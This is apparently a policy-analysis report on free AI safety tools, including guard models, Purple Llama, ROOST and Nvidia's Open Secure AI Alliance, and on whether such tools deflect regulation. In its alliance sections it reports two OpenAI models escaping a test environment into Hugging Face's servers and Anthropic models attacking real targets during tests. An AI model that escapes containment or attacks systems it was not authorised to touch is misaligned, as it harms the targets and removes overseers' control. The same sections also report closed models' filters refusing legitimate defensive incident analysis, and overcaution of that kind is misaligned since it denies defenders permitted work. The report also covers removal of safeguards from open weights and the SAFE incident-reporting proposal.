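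However, the tools support the request for voluntary standards. An agency has more reason to leave safety to companies if they seem to be working on it, and Purple Llama is one of Meta's main examples of such work. Responsible Care helped the chemical industry in roughly the same way.

Meta has opposed required tests, but it believed that its own test suite, CyberSec Eval, was the most extensive cybersecurity safety benchmark to date. There is some tension between these positions, though a company can consistently think that its test is the best available and still too immature to write into law. As long as no test is compulsory, however, each developer decides which tests to run and what to do about a bad score.

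Meta released Purple Llama after the president's order and before NTIA's call for comments in February 2024. It could therefore have known that a government review was coming, but it must have started work on the tools well before the launch. The dates fit a political motive and an ordinary product schedule about equally well.

### How NTIA responded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions on open weights because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to models.

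NTIA did not cite the existence of safeguards as its reason for this conclusion. Its executive summary and its discussion of public safety mention neither Llama Guard nor Purple Llama. NTIA's statements about safeguards only partly support Meta's position.

NTIA warned that people who have a model's weights can remove its protections with far less money and skill than it takes to train a new model. A company that rents out a closed model can screen users' inputs, but NTIA found that such methods do not work reliably once the weights are public. It added that experts have a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work.

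NTIA counted published toolkits for cyber defence among the benefits of openness. It also pointed out that deployers can build safeguards for their own purposes. For instance, a company making an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health content that a general developer might not think of. Guard models do this kind of filtering, but NTIA did not use the example to credit any company that publishes one.

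NTIA also disagreed with Meta about binding requirements, recommending that the government encourage standards and, "if appropriate", compel audits and disclosures. Meta did get the result it wanted on open weights, at least for the time being. Nothing in this outcome shows that Meta's tools influenced it, and many of the other 331 comments may have made the same case for openness.

### Positions on other rules

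Companies that publish safety tools have taken different sides on later rules, so one filing can't show how the whole industry argues. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and all four have published guard models.

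In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage serious risks. The following month, it released Petri, a free safety tool. A company can therefore support a binding rule and give away a safety tool at almost the same time.

These positions count against the claim that companies with free tools generally oppose regulation. They are much weaker evidence on whether companies use the tools to deflect it, because a company can oppose a bill without mentioning its tools, or support one bill and cite its tools against another. Whether the tools influenced a decision can only be judged from the wording of letters and filings and what officials did with them.

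### How tools earn credit under voluntary commitments

The White House commitments show more directly how developers get credit for their tools. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Meta wanted the government to build on these commitments and other voluntary frameworks.

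*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers all 16 companies. Its four authors divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. They used only information the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. All four settled the rest by discussion.

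The average score was 53.3%. These are the results for some of the companies:

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

A low score may mean that a company did little or that it published little about what it did.

Free tools counted mainly towards one question, whether the company advances AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies earned that point. Nvidia earned it for its open-source toolkit alone, and Amazon and Microsoft for safety tools they had released. Meta earned it for both its tools and its published research.

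The toolkit earned Nvidia one of 30 possible points, which raised its score from 46.7% to 50%. The scorers did not ask whether anyone used the toolkit or whether it worked. They explained that the promise was vague and that they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

However, the scorers did not give credit for tools on every question. One question was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. Meta got no point because the scorers found that its support for the teams that build Purple Llama and Llama Guard was not evidence of how much power its trust and safety staff have. Meta and Nvidia also both scored zero on the promise to protect the weights of their unreleased models, which a free guard model does not help fulfil.

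A careful scorer can give a tool small, separate credit, but a busy legislator who hears that a company "advances AI safety" may not do so. The White House set up no system for checking or reporting what the companies did.

Lyon saw another risk in government-run voluntary programmes. If companies expect a favourable programme to follow a bill's defeat, they have more reason to spend money fighting the bill. Lyon had in mind programmes that offered technical help and publicity, which amount to a small subsidy. The White House commitments mostly offered publicity, so this incentive was probably weaker.

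### When citing a tool becomes deflection

Defenders can reply that regulators should know which safeguards exist. If a free filter already prevents most of a particular harm, a law against that harm will achieve less than it appears to, and regulators will make a worse decision if the company doesn't tell them about the filter. Lyon makes a similar point about voluntary action in general, arguing that officials who weigh everyone's interests fairly will decide better with more information.

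This reply is correct but incomplete. Citing a tool becomes deflection when the company falsely implies that the tool addresses the risk the rule is meant to reduce.

Whether Llama Guard passes this test depends on who might cause the harm. The pet shop does not want its chatbot to help a customer with a cyberattack, so it has a reason to run Llama Guard, which may stop the reply. But a criminal who downloads a Llama model to plan attacks will leave the guard out. NTIA likewise observed that harms are easier to prevent if the deployer does not want them.

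NTIA's review was largely about people who might misuse models in private. The president's order concerned models that could make it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. Llama Guard is relevant to a proposal that every public chatbot should have a filter, but it has little bearing on a proposal to restrict open weights to prevent private misuse.

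Meta's answer about regaining control of weights comes closest to deflection. NTIA had asked about people the developer can no longer control, but Meta ended its answer with tools for developers who choose to cooperate. Still, Meta plainly admitted in the same answer that there is no dependable way to recall weights, which a company trying to hide the risk would be unlikely to volunteer.

CyberSec Eval does better by this standard because a developer can act on a model's score before release, while it can still withhold the weights. But that only helps if the developer runs the test and takes a bad result seriously, and Meta was asking the government not to require specific tests yet.

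Even when a tool addresses the right risk, a regulator can conclude little from it without knowing how many deployers use it and how much it catches. Meta gives neither figure for Llama Guard in its filing.

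## Is the Open Secure AI Alliance a safety project or a campaign for open models?

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with a blog post that announced free security tools and asked governments not to restrict open models. Meta's filing also covers both its safety tools and its policy requests, but they are scattered through the document.

### The events of July 2026

That month, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, as Muncaster reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026). Safety filters kept closed American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model.

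Also in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi had revived efforts inside the US government to keep American companies from using such models. Four days later, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia launched the alliance the following Monday.

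### The restrictions behind the letter

No published rule prompted the letter. Axios described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Americans would then need a licence to use their products.
- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
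- Two security offices could publish a warning against using Chinese models.
- The Commerce Department could write rules under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, and fears about cyberattacks had grown. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the options now also included sanctions and a ban on business between American cloud companies and the Chinese developers.

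These measures concerned Chinese companies, but the letter defends open weights in general. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that it never directly mentions China or Moonshot. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (full text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Someone who read only the letter might think Washington was about to restrict American models such as Llama.

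The administration supported open models in general when the letter came out. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported the same day that officials were defending open development while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The letter also defends distillation as a legitimate technique, so it was clearly written with the Chinese dispute in mind. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models.

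### What Nvidia asked for at the launch

About a fifth of Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, excluding the list of members, describes tools. Much of the rest argues for open models. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models but says that closed models carry similar risks and that the world needs both. Under the heading "A Call to Policymakers and Regulators", it asks officials to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It warns that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and leave them dependent on a few closed providers. It also wants governments and companies to invest in shared datasets, tests and attack simulators.

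Parts of the post follow the letter closely, down to the sentence opening "That future is worth building". The membership overlaps as well. The Linux Foundation listed 37 founding members on 27 July, and 29 of them appear among the letter's signatories on Microsoft's website, if SpaceX and SpaceXAI count as one. (Nvidia has since lengthened the list in its launch post. It now names more than a hundred "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which joined on 4 August.)

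At its launch, the alliance was therefore at least as much a campaign for open models as a security project. Nvidia did not hide this, and a group can campaign while also producing useful tools.

### Which tools were new

The launch post names six main contributions:

| Contribution | Member | What it does | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOOA | Nvidia | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit | New |
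| MDASH | Microsoft | Directs a group of AI agents that find bugs, debate them and prove that an attacker could use them | No new release announced |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE | Gives programs and agents an identity that other programs can verify | Public since the late 2010s |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights in a file that cannot run hidden code | Public since 2022 |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Supplies digitally signed patches for open source software | No new release announced |
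| Grok Build | SpaceXAI | Writes code, as an agent that runs in a terminal | Already open source |

NOOA is the only one that Nvidia presents as new, and Nvidia calls it a research framework, a modest label for something meant to protect critical systems. Grok Build is a coding agent rather than a defence. SpaceXAI also said it planned to publish the weights of its Grok models, which would promote open models more directly than it would protect people.

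Putting the alliance's name on older work doesn't make anyone safer. HPE was contributing to SPIFFE long before July 2026 and would presumably have continued without the alliance. The alliance could contribute by making existing tools work together, but the launch post contains no plan to do this.

A longer list, which also mixed old and new tools, followed on 4 August in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a program may do, which it had made public in 2023. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a tool from early 2024 that helps security teams attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses. Mistral's guard model, Shieldstral, came out the same day as the list. Uber published parts of ADR, a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt to the outcome. Uber finds ADR useful enough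 to run it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

The August post also promotes Nvidia's products. Under a heading about its cybersecurity software and models, Nvidia lists models for robots, medicine and self-driving cars. Several partners' contributions use Nvidia's software. Cisco's DefenseClaw is built on OpenShell, Nvidia's program for limiting what an agent can see and do. Okta is showing how agents inside OpenShell can connect safely to business applications, and CrowdStrike is retraining one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for cyber defence. Adopting these tools may well make companies safer, and it will also increase their use of Nvidia's software.

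### Do the tools address the officials' worries?

Officials had several reasons to consider restrictions. They suspected that Chinese models might contain backdoors and accused Moonshot of theft. Fortune (2026) reported that they also wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack.

The tools help somewhat with backdoors. Suppose the pet shop uses an agent built on Kimi K3 to reorder stock. OpenShell can keep the agent away from customer records, and SPIFFE lets the supplier's computers check which agent is placing the order. Safetensors stops the model's file from running hidden code when the shop loads it. Safetensors can't detect a harmful behaviour the model learned in training, but limiting the agent's access would reduce the damage.

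The tools are irrelevant to the accusation of theft and, like Llama Guard, do little to stop attackers who run a model privately. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Muncaster that safety controls on such a model are "just another layer of software", which a skilled user can remove.

Nvidia's case against restrictions therefore depends much more on the Hugging Face incident than on the tools. Nvidia says closed models could not distinguish attackers from defenders and blocked the analysis. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and examined more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

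This is a good argument against the ban under discussion, because a rule against running Chinese models could have prevented Hugging Face from using the model it did. It is less convincing as an argument for openness in general, because developers of closed models could give vetted security teams a version with looser filters. Nvidia could reply that defenders would still need someone else's permission in an emergency and have to send sensitive data to another company.

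Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, agreed that a ban was a bad idea, arguing that it would do nothing about misuse because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But Amodei rejected the letter's broader claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while preparing a defence takes years.

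The two sides disagree most about what to require before a model has caused harm. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The tools have little to do with this disagreement. NOOA could make an agent easier to test, but that wouldn't settle whether the law should require testing.

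### The critics and the absent companies

Nvidia's launch post contains no charter and no description of how members make decisions, what they must contribute or who can overrule Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the most important AI developers, were missing from the alliance. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers had to take part and that the industry needed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

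Their absence matters because some of the worst known incidents involved their models. One was OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). An alliance can share useful tools without these companies, but it will have trouble setting rules for the agents that most need them.

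It is not clear why the three companies stayed out. Opposition to the letter cannot be the whole reason, since Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed it the weekend before the launch. The companies may not want to join a project led by Nvidia. All three, along with Nvidia, helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in 2024. CoSAI has a group working on secure designs for AI agents, so the industry already had a place to do some of the alliance's work with the missing companies involved.

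### Who stood to gain

Nvidia can profit whichever company's model runs on its chips, but Tom's Hardware gives a more specific reason for it to prefer open models. Google and Amazon can replace Nvidia's chips in their data centres with AI chips they design themselves. Companies that run open models on their own machines or with smaller cloud providers don't have that option.

Nvidia also makes its own open models. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an independent index of model ability, while Kimi K2.6, an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9. A ban on Chinese models would have removed stronger competitors to Nemotron, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should be free to use them. That makes sense if selling chips matters more to Nvidia than the success of its own models.

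The closed developers would gain from restrictions because open models undercut their prices. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. According to The Decoder's summary, the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that he did not support one. These accounts can all be true, because a company can oppose a ban and still favour sanctions or limits on distillation. Restrictions might also hurt the closed labs because, as Axios notes, they could raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption.

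Both sides have a lot of money at stake, so knowing who profits does little to show who is right about security. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

The administration backed off for the time being, which the Times attributed to an outcry from Silicon Valley. It described executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta making their case in private messages and calls. Industry officials also doubted that Washington would act before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September. The summary mentions the alliance as part of Nvidia's resistance but does not credit any tool with changing an official's mind. The threat remained, though. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who said the fight over access to Chinese models was "still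 being negotiated separately".

This is better evidence of lobbying than anything in Meta's filing, because the companies asked for something specific and got it, at least temporarily. It is weak evidence that free tools were responsible for that result, because a central argument was that defenders need open models, and companies could have argued that without publishing any code.

### The move to the Linux Foundation

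The alliance grew to more than 120 organisations by 4 August and later to more than 230. On 2 September it moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects shared by competing companies. The organisations involved called the foundation a neutral home, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members.

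The move partly addresses the complaint about governance, as Anthropic's transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs did. But the Linux Foundation is neutral only between companies, not about open models. It had signed the July letter and helped found the alliance, and on launch day it published its own note asking policymakers to regard open models as defensive assets. The foundation also said that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

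The campaign continued after the move. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites new members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". It also repeats the letter's argument that open models increase competition in chips, applications and services, which is more about markets than security.

### A proposal for reporting incidents

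The alliance's most original work so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a draft system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation opened the draft for public comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Members would have to report it when an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses and keep the records, including prompts and logs of what the agent did. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines:

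- tell affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

This differs from giving away software because members would accept duties about their own conduct, including disclosing embarrassing failures. The rules would also apply equally to open and closed systems. The draft would require members to report an intrusion even if the AI system mistook a real environment for a simulation. That would cover a case like the one at Hugging Face, if the company responsible were a member.

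OpenAI was not, but it published an account of the intrusion anyway, as Anthropic did of its own incidents. The larger gain from SAFE might therefore come from companies that would otherwise keep quiet, but those companies have the least reason to join. Axios notes that SAFE would offer no legal protection to members who disclose damaging details. Its drafters modelled it on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, but American pilots who report an honest mistake to NASA can usually escape a penalty for it. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's aim as learning rather than enforcement, so a member that hid an incident might lose little. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios, though, that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

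SAFE could also serve a political purpose. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives try to set industry standards before governments legislate. This is close to what economists call pre-emption. A working reporting system would protect people sooner than a law that took years to pass, but even one that few companies used could give legislators a reason to wait.

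In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no report of a finished version had appeared by November 2026. The deadlines do not bind any company until it signs up to a final text.

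## Who uses the tools, and what would they have used otherwise?

SAFE will achieve little if few companies join it, and a guard model protects nobody until a deployer installs it. How much the free tools help therefore depends on how many deployers use them and what those deployers would have done otherwise. There is patchy evidence on the first question and almost none on the second.

### Why small deployers might need help

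The pet shop could train its own guard model, but it would have to collect examples of good and bad messages and pay people to label them. If each label cost a dollar, a set as large as the one Meta used for the first Llama Guard would cost about $14,000, not counting the cost of hiring a specialist or renting a machine for the training. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies, which would cost about $1.2 million at the same price if people did all the labelling. The work is also unpleasant, because labellers have to read threats and descriptions of abuse.

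A thousand shops that each did this on Meta's scale would spend $14 million on labels for nearly the same product. If one company does it and gives the result away, the labels cost $14,000 in total, or $14 per shop, and each further download adds almost nothing to the developer's costs.

Larger companies waste money in the same way. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) quotes Juliet Shen, who had worked at Snap, Grindr and Google, on how safety engineers have to build the same tools from scratch at every employer. Buying protection from a supplier has its own risks. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, which screened other companies' content for abuse and spam, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. One customer, the chat platform Discord, then had to build its own system.

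Discord could afford to do that. The much smaller social network Bluesky said it takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars" to match the safety measures of established platforms. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia write in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST* that small and nonprofit platforms often lack the technical expertise as well. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, deployers often add safeguards mainly to protect their reputation. An obscure pet shop has little reputation to protect, so it will probably add a filter only if that is cheap and easy.

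Web encryption is an encouraging precedent. To encrypt its traffic, a website needs a certificate, a small file that lets a visitor's browser check that it has reached the real site. Some suppliers gave away basic certificates before 2015, but site owners usually had to request, install and renew them by hand. That year the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could fetch and renew automatically, and within a few years most web traffic was encrypted. Browsers also contributed by starting to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. Still, the earlier free certificates had not led to widespread encryption, which suggests that the work deterred site owners more than the price.

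Guard models will be harder to automate than certificates. A certificate does the same job on every site, so the owner has no blocking rules to set. With a guard model, the pet shop has to choose a policy and a cut-off, and then deal with customers whose harmless messages are blocked.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an attempt to remove the need for labelled data. To train an ordinary classifier, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to imitate the labels without being given the policy. If the policy changes, they need new labels and must retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer instead supplies the written policy along with each item to be checked. Llama Guard also takes its categories as text, but it gives its verdict immediately, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first.

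Suppose the pet shop is worried about medical advice. A check might go like this:

1. The shop writes a policy: the chatbot must not give doses of medicine for animals, but it may recommend amounts of food and tell customers to call a vet.
2. A customer asks how much ibuprofen to give a limping dog, and the chatbot drafts a reply with a number in it.
3. The shop's software sends the policy and the conversation to gpt-oss-safeguard.
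4. The model works through the policy in writing: ibuprofen is a medicine, the reply contains a dose, and neither exception applies.
5. It returns the verdict that the reply breaks the policy, and the shop's software withholds the reply.

The written reasoning helps the shop correct mistakes. If the model blocks a reply about fish oil, the owner may find that the model counted fish oil as a medicine. The owner can then add a sentence to the policy, and the change applies from the next message. But the explanation may be wrong even when it sounds sensible. McKay, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, notes OpenAI's warning that the reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy.

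### Who can afford the delay and the hardware

OpenAI recommends the model for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, for deployers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. A forum moderator reviewing a reported post can wait for the reasoning, but a customer in a live chat has to wait for it before every reply, and twice if the shop also checks incoming messages. Deployers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

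The computing cost is the bigger problem for large platforms. OpenAI concedes that the model is hard to run on everything that users post, and in its own products it uses small, fast classifiers to select content that needs closer review. McKay points out that smaller organisations will need a similar arrangement, which means installing a second classifier and paying somebody to connect the two. That is difficult for a company that wanted a free tool because it had no specialists.

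According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version fits on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, running one around the clock costs $1,800 a month. The smaller version needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming computers have. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this version the practical default. Deployers can also use a copy that Microsoft hosts.

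The pet shop would probably do better with a smaller guard model. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes one that is designed to be cheap to run and has a version for phones. ROOST also distributes PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi that reads the deployer's own policy and scores a message on several categories at once. gpt-oss-safeguard therefore best suits medium-sized platforms that have moderators and unusual rules but no team to train classifiers.

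### ROOST and its projects

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, worked with OpenAI for months to find out what developers needed, test gpt-oss-safeguard and prepare its documentation. ROOST is an American charity that grew out of work at Columbia University and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Its founding partners include the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, and philanthropies including the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

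Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million. ROOST later put the total at $28.5 million, including in-kind contributions. If the money is meant to last four years, as Particle.news' *Tech Leaders Launch ROOST to Revolutionize Online Safety with Open-Source Tools* reported, ROOST has about $7 million a year.

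It has three main projects:

- Osprey is a rules engine. A platform could write a rule that flags any account sending the same link to fifty strangers in an hour, and Osprey would apply it as the messages arrive. Discord built Osprey for itself and donated it. ROOST names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, an open messaging network, as users.
- Coop is a workspace for human moderators. It organises flagged material into queues, checks it against known harmful images and helps with reports of child sexual abuse. ROOST acquired the underlying technology from a company called Cove.
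- The ROOST Model Community distributes open safety models and brings together the people who use them. It began with gpt-oss-safeguard. In July 2026 the Montreal research institute Mila (2026) and ROOST released an early version of a guard model meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide among young people.

Osprey has the best evidence of use. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day on platforms such as Bluesky. Chang writes in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025 and had outgrown its old tools. Bluesky also uses Coop, according to the show notes for Garnett's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. ROOST has also published a case study of Kyodo, a small team that uses Coop.

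These cases show that platforms will adopt free safety software and rely on it daily. They are weak evidence about free guard models, because Osprey and Coop mostly deal with what people post rather than what a chatbot writes, and neither came from a developer of large AI models.

Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* gives a much larger number, more than 360 million users on platforms that use open safety tools. This includes everyone on those platforms, whether or not a tool ever helped them. It probably also includes Discord's own users, many of whom Osprey already protected before Discord gave it away.

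### Does ROOST depend on large technology companies?

The February 2025 blog post *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request* compared ROOST's launch to "a reputation washing exercise". Its author argued that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had poor records on moderation and could use ROOST to protect themselves from liability, or as an excuse for problems they could afford to fix themselves. Google, for instance, had recently dismissed about half the staff of Jigsaw, its own unit working on moderation tools. The author also expected the free tools to need computing infrastructure that companies like Google rent out, and suggested that the money might do more good paying human moderators, but was willing to judge the software once it existed.

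The point about infrastructure is the same as the economists' argument about complements, with cloud computing as the paid product. It is somewhat persuasive, but deployers can run ROOST's tools on any machine, so no founder is guaranteed their business.

In *Launching ROOST*, ROOST's president, François, wrote that it is "not a corporate membership organization" and stressed the role of the philanthropies. François later said in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the board would anchor ROOST's independence. Google's people were well short of a majority on the seven-member board. One director worked at Google and another had been a vice president there, while the others included the president of Mozilla and Taiwan's first digital minister.

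This is a reasonable answer to the worry about formal control, but companies can have influence without a majority. ROOST's *Open by Design* explains that people who consistently do the work in an open source project gain a say in its direction. A company that can assign paid engineers to a project will usually do more of that work than volunteers can. Funding can also bring influence, but the announcement of the $28.5 million does not say how much came from each founder, so it is hard to judge how ROOST would manage without Google or OpenAI.

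Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology group OpenUK, contrasted the tools with the EU's "cumbersome and complex AI Act", which suggests some deflection from regulation at the launch. Bluesky, however, expected the tools to help small companies meet regulatory requirements.

Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, was more sympathetic but doubted that ROOST could set standards for the whole industry while Meta, Reddit and Snap stayed out. Khan also warned that small developers and nonprofits may lack the skills to adapt the tools, and suggested training, grants and technical support. (The site that published the article disclosed that the Knight Foundation funds both it and ROOST.) If Khan is right, ROOST could do more for the smallest deployers by helping them install its tools than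 by releasing another model.

### What the download counts show

Most guard models have no published list of users. The usual substitute is the download count shown on Hugging Face, which covers roughly the last month.

| Model | Date of count | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14 April 2026 | 42,900 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 14 April 2026 | 50,400 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 24 August 2026 | 5,595 |
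| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 11 June 2026 | 1,334,225 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 9 September 2026 | 4,494,080 |

Several details make it hard to believe that Meta's small detector of attacks on AI models had about 800 times as many new users as OpenAI's larger guard, which is what the table would mean if taken at face value.

Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* dates from 2024, and Meta has since replaced it with the model described in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. Anyone who wants the old model must first fill in a form with their name, date of birth and job title. 4.5 million people are unlikely to have done so in one month for an outdated model that only 399 people had ever marked as a favourite. Older software that keeps loading it is a more plausible explanation for the downloads.

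The April figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are odd too, because the large version had more downloads than the small one despite needing far more expensive hardware. By late August, the large version's count had fallen by almost 90%. The drop could mean that thousands of deployers lost interest or that one company changed its setup.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files as a download, even if the request only retrieves information about the file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the site counts repeated downloads by the same user separately. If one company starts 200 fresh cloud machines a day and each fetches the guard model at startup, that company alone generates 6,000 downloads a month, more than the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's total for August.

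Download counts can also be too low. A hosting company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. For example, Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* shows developers how to use Meta's guard model on Cloudflare's machines with a few lines of code, without downloading it. A company that saves the model on its own server can also install it on all its machines without contacting Hugging Face again. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a member of Hugging Face's research group, lists further complications, such as spam and changing network addresses, and advises researchers to allow for them.

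Companies that host models sometimes publish how often customers run them, which is closer to real use. Replicate's *meta-llama-guard-2-8b* showed that customers had run Meta's second guard model 734,900 times on its service by June 2025. But a single chatbot with 5,000 exchanges a day, each checked twice, would reach that number in under eleven weeks.

Download counts are still useful for rough comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI's page on Hugging Face listed 7.35 million monthly downloads for the general model gpt-oss-20b, about 170 times as many as for the guard made from it. The same kinds of error affect both numbers, though not necessarily to the same degree. A gap that large suggests most people who run gpt-oss-20b do not pair it with OpenAI's guard, though they may use another one.

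Better numbers probably exist, because Hugging Face sells organisations access to anonymised request logs for their own models, which they can use to count unique downloaders. But the logs would not show whether a downloader ever used the guard in a product for customers.

### What else could they have used?

When Meta released the first Llama Guard, a deployer already had several alternatives. It could go without a filter, pay for a closed chat model with built-in filtering, or buy moderation from Microsoft, Amazon or a specialist such as Hive or Checkstep. It could use a free online service such as Perspective API if it was willing to share customers' messages with another company. Academic researchers had also published classifiers for insults and hate speech, though a classifier trained on rude comments may miss a polite reply that contains instructions for a crime.

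When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, deployers could already choose among free guard models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, so a defence of the release has to show what it added. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, called it the first open source reasoning model that lets organisations bring their own definitions of harm. That matters much more to a gaming forum with its own rules about cheating than to a shop that wants to block threats and would have been satisfied with Llama Guard.

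The likely alternative differs from one deployer to the next:

- A shop that rents a closed chatbot would have relied on the built-in filter, so a free guard adds a second layer.
- A startup that runs an open model might have used another free guard or nothing. It has the most to gain in safety.
- A platform that already pays for moderation may mainly save money. Its users are safer only if the free tool works better, or if the platform spends the savings on protecting them.
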